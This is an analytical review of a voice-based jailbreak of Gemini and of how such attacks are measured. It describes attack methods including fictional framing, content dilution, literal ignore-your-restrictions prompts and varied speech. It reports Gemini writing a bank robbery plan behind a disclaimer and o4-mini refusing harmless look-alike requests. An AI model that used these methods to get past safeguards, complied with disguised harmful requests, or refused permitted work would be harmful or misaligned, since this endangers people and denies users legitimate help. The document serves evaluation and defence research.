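Shen and colleagues published a spoken attack on GPT-4o in May 2024, some nine months before the Flanking Attack. Chiu and colleagues cite the earlier attack as an inspiration, but in their abstract they wrongly call the Flanking Attack the first voice-based jailbreak of multimodal models.

The Flanking Attack was also not the first voice jailbreak of Gemini. *Audio Is the Achilles' Heel* had described a speech-specific jailbreak against a Gemini model in October 2024. The claim would therefore fail even if the attack by Shen and colleagues were set aside as really a text attack, on the grounds that it probably targeted a chained pipeline. Chiu and colleagues don't make this argument.

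More narrowly, the paper may well be the first to combine voice with this kind of dilution in a single language, and to have the attacked model grade the results from a log. The grading method contributed more to the size of the study than the attack did, because it let a small team process thousands of answers.

### Limits the authors state

Chiu and colleagues list several limits of their study, including that they used only English. They sometimes describe this as testing "monolingual" models, but Gemini handles many languages and only the prompts were monolingual. They expect mixing languages to strengthen the attack, because Upadhayay and Behzadan had found that forbidden questions in less common languages often got past safeguards.

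They did not vary the pitch, tone or speed of the voice. They also note that sound loses energy and becomes distorted as it travels through the air, which can weaken an attack. Sending files through an API avoids this, so the 0.81 may not hold for someone speaking to a device across a room. *AudioJailbreak* accounts for the effect of a room by including its echo when computing the attack sounds.

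The prompts also had a fixed structure. The authors suggest that later studies vary the order of the requests and the sentence form. Such a study could test their theory about where filters are sensitive, and could also add the missing condition with flanking alone.

The paper calls the attack universal but tests it only on the Gemini family, so it has no evidence that the prompts transfer to other models. It explains that Gemini was the only multimodal model open to outside users at the time. That claim was too strong, since Qwen2-Audio, an open model that accepts speech, had come out in 2024.

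The last stated limit is that Google keeps updating Gemini, which can close old weaknesses. The paper recommends monitoring updates and testing again after each one. New results for the Flanking Attack would be hard to interpret, because the paper doesn't name the version of Gemini it tested. If a new test produced a rate of 0.30, nobody could tell whether Google had repaired the weakness or whether the original 0.81 came from a version that had always been easier to fool.

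## When the attacked model grades its own answers

The Flanking Attack's 0.81 success rate is based largely on Gemini's own judgments of its answers. Chiu and colleagues gave Gemini the attack log and a new instruction to compare each answer with Google's policy and identify violations.

This saves a lot of reading. One person would need 70 hours to read 2,100 answers at two minutes each. Gemini could grade them all in 42 requests if each request contained 50 answers, as in the two published verdicts.

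Chiu and colleagues also say that self-assessment makes detection more accurate, but they give no evidence for this. Neither the main text nor the appendices compare Gemini's verdicts with human labels, so readers can't tell how often Gemini was right. Feng and colleagues compared their model judge with human annotations but still warn that its biases may affect borderline cases.

### What the published verdicts look like

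In its verdict on the bank robbery request, Gemini reported 37 violations and 13 acceptable answers, but its lists contain 37 and 12, with answer 9 missing from both. The missing answer changes the violation rate by two points at most. Grading the answers one at a time and counting the results with a program would avoid this mistake.

Gemini seems to have applied a sensible rule to this batch. It flagged answers that gave information or guidance about the robbery, even if they included a disclaimer, and passed those that kept to the cake recipe or stressed that the scenario was fictional without giving instructions.

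The other verdict, on a request to override a software safety filter, looks much less careful. Gemini flagged 49 of the 50 answers, and one of its reasons was that ideas for exploiting game mechanics or causing glitches could encourage unethical behaviour. Some of those answers may have been about cheating in a game. A judge that looks for policy violations can count such answers as successes even though they are of little use to an attacker who wants to disable a real filter.

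Using the target as the judge adds risks. If Gemini answered a question because it didn't detect the harm, it might miss the harm again when grading. The log also contained the prompts, so Gemini read the same fiction a second time. A model might also grade its own text leniently. *Say It Differently* (2025), a study that attacked several Qwen models, used GPT-4.1 as its main judge to avoid bias, even though a Qwen judge had agreed slightly better with two human annotators. Gemini's verdict of 49 out of 50 shows little sign of leniency, though.

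### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

A judge can make two kinds of mistake. It can miss a real success, or it can flag an attack that failed. Call the true success rate $\theta$. The detection rate $d$ is the share of real successes that the judge flags, and the false-positive rate $f$ is the share of failures that it flags. The observed rate $p$ then has two parts:

$$p = d\,\theta + f\,(1-\theta)$$

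Solving for $\theta$ gives the true rate:

$$\theta = \frac{p-f}{d-f}$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this correction to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. For an observed rate of 0.81, it gives very different answers depending on the judge:

| Detection rate | False-positive rate | True success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.81 |
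| 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.65 |

Without human labels, there is no way to know which row is closest to Gemini. The 0.81 could be too high or too low.

The published rates put loose limits on Gemini's errors as a judge. If a judge flags successes more readily than failures, the share of answers it flags overall must lie between its false-positive rate and its detection rate. On that assumption, Gemini caught roughly 81% or more of the real successes. For bare requests, it flagged about 6% of answers (or 12%, if the printed average is right), so it seldom flagged failures there.

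This second limit doesn't apply to the full attack. A failed bare request usually produces a plain refusal, which is easy to grade, but a failed full attack can produce a playful half-answer surrounded by household tips, and Gemini might flag many of those. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) makes the general point that the correction misleads if the judge's error rates were measured on content that is easier or harder to grade than the content it is now grading.

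Gemini's grading errors also affect comparisons between versions of the attack. If its error rates were the same with and without flanking, the true gain would be the observed 24 points divided by $d-f$, which is more than 24 points. But if flanking made Gemini flag more failures by mistake, part of the observed gain would come from the grading.

### How often model judges agree with people

Some studies have found very good agreement between judge models and human experts. For *GuidedBench* (2025), two experts independently labelled 700 answers drawn at random from 32,491. Three judge models agreed with each expert on between 88.5% and 97.1% of the answers. The best judge, DeepSeek-v3, agreed with each expert more often than the experts agreed with each other (93.4%).

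Model judges can also be very consistent. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) ran three small judges three times each over 900 answers. Taking the majority verdict changed the number of answers each judge counted as compliance by at most three. Tired human graders would struggle to be that consistent. However, the three judges were consistently wrong, so consistency doesn't show that a judge is accurate.

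*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) gives the error rates that the correction needs. The paper's judge, built for the research organisation FAR.AI, combines three scores from GPT-5.4-mini: how far the answer complies, how relevant it is, and how much of a list of harmful details it contains. An attack counts as successful only if all three scores are high enough. The team compared the judge with human labels on 600 answers and rechecked every disagreement without seeing the earlier labels.

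The judge's labels matched the final labels 89.0% of the time. It labeled 2.3% of failures as successes, but missed 23.6% of real successes overall and 33% of those in biology. So this judge understates success rates when attacks often work.

It would be tempting to borrow these error rates for Gemini, but they give an impossible result:

$$\frac{0.81-0.023}{0.764-0.023}\approx 1.06$$

A judge this strict would flag only about 76% of answers even if every attack succeeded. Gemini flagged 81%, so it must have judged differently, and measuring its error rates would require labeling its own verdicts as right or wrong.

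Other judges err in the opposite direction. *MultiBreak* (2026) compared two judges with human labels on answers from five models. Llama Guard, a safety-screening model, marked many harmless answers as unsafe. A GPT judge had a low false-positive rate but agreed poorly with the human labels on two of the models.

### Why one study found judges close to chance

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results. The study ran five kinds of attack on four open models and compared four widely used judges with 6,642 human labels. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, many of the judges did little better than guessing.

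These results are compatible with the good ones because the answers were much harder to grade. The researchers labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful. This removed nearly all the plain refusals, which judges usually get right and which push up agreement in other studies. By the study's own counts, people found 5,205 of the flagged answers harmless and 1,437 harmful. (The paper attaches the matching percentages, 78% and 22%, to the wrong groups.)

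The Flanking Attack's answers may be closer to this hard set than to a typical mix, since few of them can have been plain refusals. The comparison is loose, though, because *A Coin Flip for Safety* used small and mid-sized models, and some of its attacks added gibberish that can distort the answers.

The study also shows how repeated attempts make a false positive more likely. One of its attacks tried up to 10,000 variants of a question and counted as a success if the judge flagged any of the answers. With that many attempts, even a judge that wrongly flags only 1% of failed ones is very likely to flag at least one. On one of the models, this attack had the highest success rate before correction and the lowest afterwards.

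That correction multiplies the success rate by the share of flagged answers that people confirmed. It can only lower the rate, because the researchers didn't label any of the answers that the first judge did not flag, so they couldn't count the successes it missed.

The full correction wouldn't work well here either. One average the study reports is 57% accuracy on an evenly split set, which means the judge's detection rate is only 0.14 higher than its false-positive rate. The correction divides by this gap, so an error of one point in the observed rate becomes an error of about seven points in the corrected rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns of the same problem when a judge's two rates are close together.

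Adding more judges doesn't necessarily help. On some requests, the four judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. When three of them misjudged an answer, the fourth usually did too, and its accuracy in these cases was as low as 17%. Replacing Gemini as the judge with another company's model would remove any leniency towards its own text, but many of the same errors might remain.

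### Fiction can fool the judge too

Bin Safi's study is especially relevant to the Flanking Attack because it included fictional framings. Qwen2.5-7B received 100 harmful requests, each disguised in nine ways. Eight judges with the same instructions then classified each of the 900 answers as a refusal, an evasion, compliance or gibberish.

The judges' estimates of compliance ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. On a second set of 900 answers, from Gemma 3 12B, the Llama-3.1-8B judge found no compliance. It still agreed with the study's reference judge on 78.0% of them, but labeling every answer a refusal would have produced 71.6% agreement. A judge that never detects a successful attack can therefore have a fairly high overall agreement rate.

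Much of the trouble seems to come from the instructions, which defined an evasive answer as one that retreats into fiction, role-play or disclaimers without giving harmful detail. The small judges apparently classed fictional answers as evasive even when they gave harmful detail. In the first set, the reference judge found 26 cases of compliance among the fictional framings. Two of the small judges marked none of the 26 as compliance, while the larger gpt-oss-20b marked all of them.

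*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) had already found that small changes, such as to an answer's style, could raise the share of harmful answers a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points.

Bin Safi's reference judge was itself a Gemini model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Four people labelled small samples of 99 and 89 answers from the two sets. Their labels put compliance at 27.1% and 28.2%, while Gemini's labels for the same answers put it at 16.5% and 14.9%. The human labels often differed from Gemini's on which answers counted as evasive.

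If Chiu and colleagues' judge had the same tendency, the true success rate would be above 0.81. But their judge was an older Gemini with different instructions, and it was grading Gemini's own answers. The verdict that flagged 49 of 50 answers also suggests that the judge was more likely to flag too many answers than too few.

### Empty successes

Even a correct verdict can overstate the danger if the definition of success is too broad. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) found that many answers counted as successful jailbreaks were useless. Its score depends on how specific and convincing an answer is, as well as whether the model refused.

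The crudest judges look for stock refusal phrases and count everything else as a success. *PandaGuard* (2025) found that such a judge gave much higher success rates than three language models used as judges. Its agreement with them was 0.07 to 0.13, on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Language models can make similar mistakes. Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026), in *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, describe a request for ways to mine cryptocurrency on hacked devices without detection. The target explained how to investigate a hacked wallet instead, and a model judge counted this as a success. When the team changed only the judge model, the measured success rate of one attack went from 6% to 88%. (Each judge also guided the attack as it ran, so part of this difference may be in the attacks themselves.)

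Davis and colleagues propose a way to catch empty answers. A model sees only the answer and writes the request that the answer's content would satisfy. Another call writes five decoys, which resemble the original request but ask for something different. The judge then compares the reconstructed request with each decoy and picks the one that asks for the same thing as the original, or picks neither if neither does. The attack counts as successful if the reconstruction wins most comparisons.

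This reduced the spread between judges from 82 points to 12 for the attack above. It almost never mistook a refusal for a success, but it missed many real successes. On substantive harmful answers, its average error was 0.425 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.621 for a plain yes-or-no judge. The team tested it only with fairly small judge models.

Researchers also disagree about what human labellers should count as harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* includes partial answers full of caveats, and even instructions that wouldn't work, provided the model was trying to comply. Timm and colleagues require specific, actionable guidance. Gemini's remark that a forger would need a good scanner and printer would probably count as harmful under the first standard but not the second. Chiu and colleagues would need to choose a standard before they could use human labels to measure how accurately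 Gemini graded its answers.

### Grading spoken conversations

The published answers to the Flanking Attack are text, so Gemini only had to read them. Judging a spoken conversation is harder because tone can matter and transcripts contain mistakes.

*LALM-as-a-Judge* (Ivry and Watanabe, 2026) took 100 harmless spoken dialogues and made 24,000 unsafe versions, each with one turn replaced by something harmful. Audio-language models then scored the dialogues from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). Gemini-2.5-Flash ranked the five levels of severity correctly, but its scores barely changed. At the level it separated least well from the safe originals, its average score fell by only 0.08, whether it heard the dialogue or read an exact transcript. MiniCPM-o-4.5 scored unsafe dialogues higher on average than safe ones at one or more severity levels.

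Ivry and Watanabe call this drop in score "sensitivity", a word that often means the detection rate. The drop can't replace $d$ in the correction, because a judge whose scores fall by 0.08 might catch nearly all unsafe dialogues or very few, depending on the cut-off and how much its scores vary.

Transcribing the speech first created a different problem. With exact transcripts, a text-only Llama judge lowered its score by an average of at least 0.457 at every level of severity. With automatic transcripts, the average drop was less than 0.29, even though the software got only about 2% to 5% of the words in the unsafe turns wrong. Those errors presumably included some of the words that made the turns harmful.

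Five human raters checked the study's dataset by listening to 160 dialogues. They recognised 97.2% of the unsafe dialogues but also marked 15.3% of the safe ones as unsafe. These figures measure the raters' accuracy, so they can't be used as the model judges' error rates.

### A cheaper check on the 0.81

Chiu and colleagues could have estimated the true rate without reading all 2,100 answers. They could have drawn random samples from the answers Gemini flagged and from those it passed, and had people label both without seeing the verdicts. If people confirm a share $a$ of the flagged answers and find successes in a share $b$ of the others, the estimate is

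$$\theta = 0.81\,a + 0.19\,b$$

Suppose they confirm 80% of the flagged answers and find that Gemini missed a success in 30% of the rest. The estimated true rate would then be about 71%. With 200 answers from each group, the margin of error from sampling would be about five points either way, or somewhat more if many of the answers were to the same question. At two minutes each, the 400 answers would take one person about 13 hours. A second labeller should read at least some of the answers, because people make mistakes as well.

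## Why a model breaks a policy it can state and apply

In one of the successful attacks that Chiu and colleagues published, Gemini produced a bank robbery plan, prefaced by a disclaimer that the plan was fictional entertainment and that the model did not condone illegal activities. The researchers later relied on the same model to find answers like this in a log and flag them as violations.

The paper's title, "Do as I say not as I do", probably means that Gemini can apply Google's policy to finished answers but doesn't follow it while answering, though the main text never explains the phrase.

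The study's method exaggerates the contrast because Gemini was the main judge of its own answers. A forbidden answer that Gemini later failed to flag was left out of the count unless a human inspector caught it. In any study where the target model is the only judge, it will have flagged every violation that was counted.

### Measuring the gap

It is better to start from the requests. Researchers can ask a model whether each harmful request breaks its policy, and separately send it the same requests to answer. The gap between stated policy and behaviour is then

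$$\text{gap}=\frac{\text{requests classed as violations and answered}}{\text{requests classed as violations}}$$

Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests, with these results:

| | Answered | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classed as a violation | 54 | 36 | 90 |
| Not classed as a violation | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The gap is 54/90, or 0.60. The other six answers are failures of recognition, because the model did not class those requests as violations. Better detection of harm might prevent those six answers but would not prevent the 54.

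The model also answered 6 of the 10 requests it did not recognise, which is again 60%. So in this example, recognising a violation makes no difference to whether the model answers. If it had instead answered all 10 unrecognised requests and 50 of the recognised ones, the gap would be only slightly lower, at 0.56, but recognition would be preventing many answers. A study that reports the gap should therefore also report how often the model answers requests it doesn't recognise as violations.

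The gap differs from the share of answers that went to recognised requests, which is 54/60, or 0.90. The Gemini study doesn't include the data needed to calculate either number, because Gemini classified its answers but not the requests.

### An audit of stated policies

*Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (Mittal, 2026) compared what four models said about their safety policies with what they did. Each model described its policy for 45 categories of harm. A judge model sorted the descriptions into absolute rules, rules with conditions, and rules that also depend on how the user frames the request. The judge was DeepSeek-V3.1, one of the four models, although the paper calls it external to them. In new conversations, the models then received 450 harmful requests and 9,000 reworded versions. They also received sets of requests that test for needless refusals, including one set of harmless requests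 that look harmful.

| Model | Consistency score | Refused, original wording | Refused, reworded | Refused, harmless look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.80 | 94% | 75% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.55 | 67% | 23% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.29 | 66% | 14% | 87% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.25 | 56% | 19% | 30% |

The consistency score is the share of requests on which the model did what its stated rule predicted. The three kinds of rule each predicted a refusal for all 9,450 harmful requests, so the score is much closer to a refusal rate than to a test of whether a model follows its own particular rules.

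GPT-4.1's numbers are also hard to reconcile. Its score would be about 0.25 based on its refusal rates and about 0.80 based on its 1,879 recorded violations out of 9,450 requests, but the paper gives 0.545. The refusal rates cover only valid responses, which may explain some of the difference.

Some mismatches look more like badly stated policies than dangerous behaviour. DeepSeek-V3.1 described an absolute rule against helping with religious proselytising, then wrote a social media post promoting Hinduism when asked. It broke this rule on all 10 of the original requests in the category. Most people would probably want it to change the rule rather than its behaviour. Mittal acknowledges that the structured questions may have led models to state stricter rules than they otherwise would. The instructions also included a warning that a test of the models' behaviour would follow.

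The audit shows that a model's description of its policy poorly predicts what the model will do. The audit doesn't show how often a model answers a request that it would itself class as a violation, because its questions covered only categories of requests.

### Helpfulness against safety

Mittal traces two common explanations of jailbreaks to a 2023 paper by Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt. One is that a model's training objectives compete. Developers train a model to follow instructions but also to refuse some of them, and a jailbreak can make the model more likely to follow an instruction without hiding the harm. An answer that opens with a disclaimer and then complies looks like a compromise between these objectives. Chiu and colleagues similarly interpret Gemini's disclaimers as an attempt to keep to ethical limits, though Gemini still answered.

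There is some evidence that a large gap between what a model says and what it does can arise without any loss of judgement. In *Behind Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) retrained small Qwen and Llama models to comply with harmful requests, then tested them. After one kind of retraining, the models complied almost completely but, when asked, still judged the same requests to be violations about as firmly as the original models did. The Flanking Attack may not have worked in this way, because retraining changes the model itself, while a jailbreak prompt changes only the input.

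### Unfamiliar forms of input

The other explanation Mittal mentions is that safety training doesn't extend to everything a model can understand. All four models in the audit refused reworded requests less often than the originals, by 19 to 52 percentage points.

The true drops may be smaller. A program first sorted the responses by looking for refusal phrases, and the paper's examples of these phrases are all in English. Some of the reworded requests were in Chinese, so the program could have counted a refusal written in Chinese as compliance.

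Rewording can also make harm harder to recognise. If the model answers because it missed the harm, that is a failure of recognition, not a gap between what it says and what it does. A gap requires the model to recognise the violation in one form but answer the request in another. This could have happened in the Gemini study if Gemini received part of the attack as speech and later received the answers as text.

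This explanation looks fairly weak for speech, though, because Gemini-3-Pro refused spoken requests more often than typed ones. It fits the results for harmful pictures better.

### Separate signals for harm and refusal

The best evidence for a real gap comes from studying the models' internals. As a language model reads a prompt, it converts each piece of text into a long list of numbers. Researchers can look for patterns in these numbers that track a property such as harmfulness.

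*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared the internal activations of three older open models at the end of the user's request and just before the answer begins. When a model answered a harmful request, its activations resembled those for other harmful requests at the end of the request, but resembled those for harmless requests just before the answer. Harmless requests that a model refused showed the opposite pattern. The activations therefore seem to track harm at the end of the request and refusal just before the answer.

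To test this, the team altered the numbers directly. They gave the models harmless requests, each followed by a question asking whether the request could cause harm. Strengthening the harm signal changed the answer from no to yes. Strengthening the refusal signal generally left the answer at no, even though the same change made the models refuse harmless requests that came without the question. So the models could refuse a request without judging it harmful.

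Some of the tested jailbreaks weakened the model's internal refusal signal but left its harm signal strong, as we would expect if the model recognized a harmful request and complied anyway. But jailbreaks based on persuasion sometimes made a harmful request register as harmless. In those cases the model failed to recognize the harm, so no single explanation covers every jailbreak.

Zhao and colleagues also used the harm signal to classify plain harmful requests that the models had answered. It flagged 93.9% of them in Llama 2, 59.3% in Llama 3 and 54.6% in Qwen2. These figures correspond to the 54/60 in the earlier example, not to the gap. If the signal measures recognition fairly, over 40% of the failures in both Llama 3 and Qwen2 were failures to recognise harm.

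#### What a fictional framing changes

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, tested four open models with harmful requests placed in role-play scenarios, a disguise closer to the one in the Flanking Attack. Average refusal rates ranged from 41.0% to 99.4% without the role-play and from 0% to 10.4% with it.

They paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic. Subtracting the average internal state for the harmless requests from the average for the harmful ones gives a contrast. If $r$ is the contrast for plain requests and $\delta$ is the contrast for framed ones, the share of the original signal that survives is

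$$\frac{\delta\cdot r}{r\cdot r}$$

A value of 1 means the framing left the signal at full strength, and 0 means none of the signal remains in its original direction.

For framed requests that the models no longer refused, 0.75 to 0.80 of the signal survived at the request, but only 0.09 to 0.14 survived where the answer begins. For framed requests that they still refused, 0.26 to 0.30 survived where the answer begins. These ranges cover the three models that had examples of both outcomes.

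The high values at the request may partly reflect its wording and not a judgement about it, because the request has the same words with and without the framing. The low values at the start of the answer matter more, because changing the signal there also changed what the models did. Restoring the signal brought refusal back to 100% in the best cases, although the team built and tested this edit on the same requests.

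*HARC* (2026) tracked signals of harm and refusal while the model wrote its answer. With two of the three known attacks it examined, both signals came back strongly after the model had started writing, too late to change the answer. This would explain why a model gives a disclaimer and then complies. *HarmThoughts* (2026), which labels the steps in models' written reasoning, has a category for a safety gesture made after the decision to comply.

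All of this work used text. Foo and Lee found that refusal of spoken requests depends mostly on the text part of an audio-language model. This suggests that the same separation could exist in these models, but that needs its own test. Outside researchers can't check Gemini this way without access to its internal numbers.

### Judging a finished answer

Judging an answer may also be easier than not writing a harmful one. A judge sees the whole answer and only has to decide whether it breaks the policy, while a model writing an answer has to choose its opening words before there is anything harmful to recognise. Once it has started a list of steps, the most natural continuation is the next step. In *HARC*, the harm signal returns late, which fits this explanation but doesn't show that judging is easier.

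Training may widen the gap between what a model says and what it does if it teaches the two separately. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Say One Thing and Do Another*, wrote 1,225 pairs of questions. One question in each pair asks for an opinion, a value or a piece of economic theory, and the other presents the same choice in a concrete situation. GPT-4 Turbo's answers matched in 76% of the pairs and Llama-2-7B-Chat's in 49%, while guessing would match in 50%.

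The team then retrained several open models to reverse their original answers, using only one kind of question. The models' answers to the other kind changed much less, and many moved in the wrong direction. None of these questions involved refusing a harmful request, but if refusals work the same way, teaching a model to recite its safety policy might do little to make it refuse.

Mismatches between what models say and what they do are evidently common, so the one in the Gemini study is not necessarily specific to jailbreaks. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) reports that models described themselves as 77.5% altruistic on average but acted altruistically 65.6% of the time. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) found substantial differences between stated values and actions in six models.

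### Is there really an inconsistency?

Gemini's behavior may not be inconsistent, because a language model's output depends on its input, and Gemini had very different inputs in its two roles. When it answered, it was responding to a fiction and several harmless requests. When it judged, it had finished answers and an instruction to compare them with Google's policy. A model's judgments need not stay the same from one conversation to another, though using the name "Gemini" for both roles suggests one person who breaks their own rules.

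The instructions alone could have produced much of the difference. Asking a model to look for violations suggests that there are some to find and directs its attention to the policy, while the published attack prompts did neither. A sensible policy also allows some fiction about crime, so a model might treat a request as acceptable storytelling when responding to it, but apply a stricter reading when asked to look for violations.

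Chance can also produce a gap between how a model classifies a request and how it responds. A model might always classify a request as a violation, yet refuse it in only 70% of attempts and answer it in the other 30%. This is a reliability problem, and it can occur without the model interpreting the policy in two conflicting ways.

The same objection applies to the question pairs in the study by Xu and colleagues. In one pair, the first question is whether children should learn to compete or to cooperate, and the second asks a summer camp counsellor to choose between an individual obstacle course and team challenges. Someone could favour cooperation in general and still run an obstacle course on a particular afternoon.

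Poor measurement can also make mismatches appear where there are none. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) compared the decisions models stated in their reasoning with the actions they then took. A program that searched the reasoning for phrases found mismatches in 26.4% of cases for a Haiku model and 22.0% for a Flash-Lite model. When the models had to mark their decision with an explicit label, the rates fell to 0.7% and 1.8%. The program had often mistaken an option mentioned in passing for the model's decision.

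These objections are strong against the Gemini study, which changed the input, the task and the instructions all at once. They are weaker against Zhao and colleagues and Chowdhury and colleagues, who measured the harm and refusal signals within the same prompt. They found that the harm signal stayed fairly strong while the signal that leads to refusal weakened, which a difference in context can't explain. Still, an internal signal is not the same as a stated policy. The evidence supports a real separation between recognising harm and refusing, at least in some open models, but it doesn't establish that Gemini contradicted itself.

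Even if it did not, the forbidden answers remain a problem, because Google's policy applies to everything Gemini writes.

### A test that keeps the context fixed

A better test would give the model exactly the same disguised request in several separate conversations, with the same recording if the attack uses speech. In one conversation the model answers. In another, a neutral question follows the request and asks whether answering it would break the policy. Other versions change one thing at a time:

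| What the model receives | Task | What it helps measure |
|---|---|---|
| Disguised request | Answer | Compliance |
| Disguised request | Classify | Recognition in the same context |
| Plain request | Classify | How much the disguise hides the harm |
| Disguised request and the policy | Answer | Whether having the policy at hand helps |
| Disguised request and the model's own answer | Classify | Whether harm is easier to see once written out |

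The test should include harmless requests in the same disguise, because a model that calls everything a violation would otherwise appear to recognise harm perfectly. People, or at least a different model, should decide whether the answers comply. Each version needs several attempts per request, to separate a stable gap from random variation.

The results could change the diagnosis. In the earlier example, the model recognised 90 of 100 requests as violations. Suppose those were plain requests, and that it recognises only 50 of them when they are disguised. If it answers 15 of those 50 and 45 of the other 50, it still answers 60 in total, but the gap is now 15/50, or 0.30, and most of the answers result from the model failing to recognise a violation.

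Asking the model about the policy always changes the context slightly, because the question draws attention to harm. Reading internal signals avoids this problem, but it requires access to the model's internals and a way to decide how strong a signal must be to count as recognition. Using both methods on an open audio-language model would be more convincing than using either one alone.

### Training models to reason from the policy

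If a model applies its policy correctly when told to, developers could train it to do so every time by having it write out how the policy applies to a request before it answers. Chiu and colleagues mention this kind of training as a way to teach general safety concepts instead of reactions to particular examples.

The evidence here is indirect. In Mittal's audit, o4-mini was the only model that reasons before it answers. It had the highest consistency score and the smallest drop on reworded requests. But it also refused all of the harmless look-alikes. On another set, with 250 safe requests and 200 unsafe ones, it refused 76% overall. Even if it refused every unsafe request, it must also have refused at least 57% of the safe ones:

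$$\frac{0.76\times 450-200}{250}\approx 0.57$$

That would be a lot to give up for consistency. But the audit counted blocks by the hosting company's content filter as refusals by o4-mini, so some of these refusals may have had nothing to do with the model's reasoning. The comparison included only one reasoning model, so it can't separate the effects of reasoning, safety training and the filter.

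The model was also worse at stating its policy. For 13 of the 45 categories, it gave no description clear enough to classify, and in the published example it declined to answer. When Mittal lowered the scores to account for this, o4-mini's score fell from 0.80 to 0.57, barely above GPT-4.1's.

Asking a model to reason doesn't help much. Xu and colleagues had models explain the belief behind each choice before making it. GPT-4's score rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, and ChatGLM3's fell from 0.54 to 0.48. Some of the explanations were reasonable but didn't match what the model had said elsewhere.

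Reasoning can also lead a model to comply. One category in *HarmThoughts* covers cases where a model interprets the user's purpose charitably and uses that interpretation to justify a harmful answer. Chowdhury and colleagues cite earlier role-play experiments in which models complied despite identifying the danger in their written reasoning.

Training on principles and actions together looks more promising. After Xu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on matching examples of both, its score rose to 0.86, compared with 0.71 when they only repeated the original questions. Two other models gained less, 7 and 10 points. A safety version might pair a question about whether a disguised request breaks the policy with the correct response to that request. It would also need testing on harmless fiction, since a model could otherwise score perfectly by refusing every story.

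### Having models check themselves

The other remedy is to have the model consider the policy again, either before it answers or after it writes a draft. A check given only the draft and the policy can evaluate the text without the fiction that led the model to write it.

Kabir and Tiganj added one instruction telling their retrained models to reflect on safety before answering. They scored harm from 1 to 5, and the two models that had kept their judgement both started at 5. Reflection cut the Qwen model's score to 1.00 and the Llama model's to 2.70.

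Kabir and Tiganj conclude that reflection works because these models could still recognise violations. Their other results support this only for Qwen. After a different kind of retraining had badly damaged the models' judgement, reflection lowered Qwen's score only from 4.8 to 4.1, but it lowered Llama's from 4.9 to 2.5, a slightly larger drop than in the Llama model with intact judgement. Reflection may therefore work partly by prompting the model to be cautious, whether or not it recognises the particular harm. If so, it could also increase refusals of harmless requests, which this test did not include.

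Another kind of check needs less computation because it reads the model's internal harm signal before the model answers and requires no extra text. Zhao and colleagues compared this method, which they call Latent Guard, with the screening model Llama Guard 3. Latent Guard detected 41.6% to 75.0% of successful persuasion jailbreaks, depending on the model, while Llama Guard 3 detected 0% to 17.8%. But for fixed-template jailbreaks against Qwen2, Latent Guard detected 53.5% and Llama Guard 3 detected 91.4%.

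Latent Guard also misclassified between 0% and 21.5% of the harmless requests that the models had wrongly refused. These were unusually difficult cases, so its error rate on ordinary requests might be lower.

Directly strengthening the refusal signal causes far more refusals of harmless requests. When Chowdhury and colleagues reversed the internal effect of the fictional scenario, these refusals rose by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. The edit made the models more likely to refuse in general but no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

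For a check on the finished draft, the likely effect depends on the same two error rates as any other judge. If it catches a share $d$ of harmful answers and wrongly blocks a share $f$ of harmless ones, an attack success rate $s$ and a benign refusal rate $b$ become

$$s_{\text{new}}=s(1-d),\qquad b_{\text{new}}=b+(1-b)f$$

Suppose an attack succeeds 81% of the time, and the check catches 80% of harmful answers and wrongly blocks 5% of harmless ones. The attack's success rate falls to about 16%, while a 4% refusal rate on harmless requests rises to about 9%. That would be a good trade for many uses, but the check delays every answer. The delay matters more in spoken conversation, where people expect a reply almost at once.

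A self-check hinders an attacker much less if they can try again. If each attempt has an independent 16% chance of getting past both the model and the check, ten attempts give about an 83% chance that at least one will work. A self-check is therefore not much of an obstacle to a determined attacker unless the system also limits or detects repeated attempts.

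## Audio attacks compared under the same conditions in 2026

In May 2026, Feng and colleagues measured attacks, defences and refusals of harmless requests together on ten open audio-language models. They used 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests from the public benchmark JailbreakBench and gave each model only audio.

Three of their five attacks were semi-automated. The researchers wrote a short rule for each strategy, a language model rewrote every request to fit it, and a speech synthesiser read the result aloud. The strategies were narrative framing, content dilution and literal jailbreaks, which openly push the model to ignore its restrictions. Each request got one rewrite and one attempt. The other two attacks varied the recording 20 times, either by changing the speaking style or by processing the sound, and counted as successful if any version worked.

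A language model judged the answers and counted only specific, usable or directly requested harmful content as a success. Its agreement with human labels was 0.858, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Attack | No defence | Input guard | Defensive prompt | Seconds per request, no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain speech | 0.071 | 0.044 | 0.003 | 3.3 |
| Literal jailbreak | 0.176 | 0.004 | 0.073 | 10.7 |
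| Content dilution | 0.165 | 0.152 | 0.093 | 11.2 |
| Narrative framing | 0.376 | 0.162 | 0.097 | 11.9 |
| Processed sound, best of 20 | 0.223 | 0.189 | 0.022 | 58.5 |
| Varied speaking style, best of 20 | 0.458 | 0.441 | 0.098 | 74.8 |
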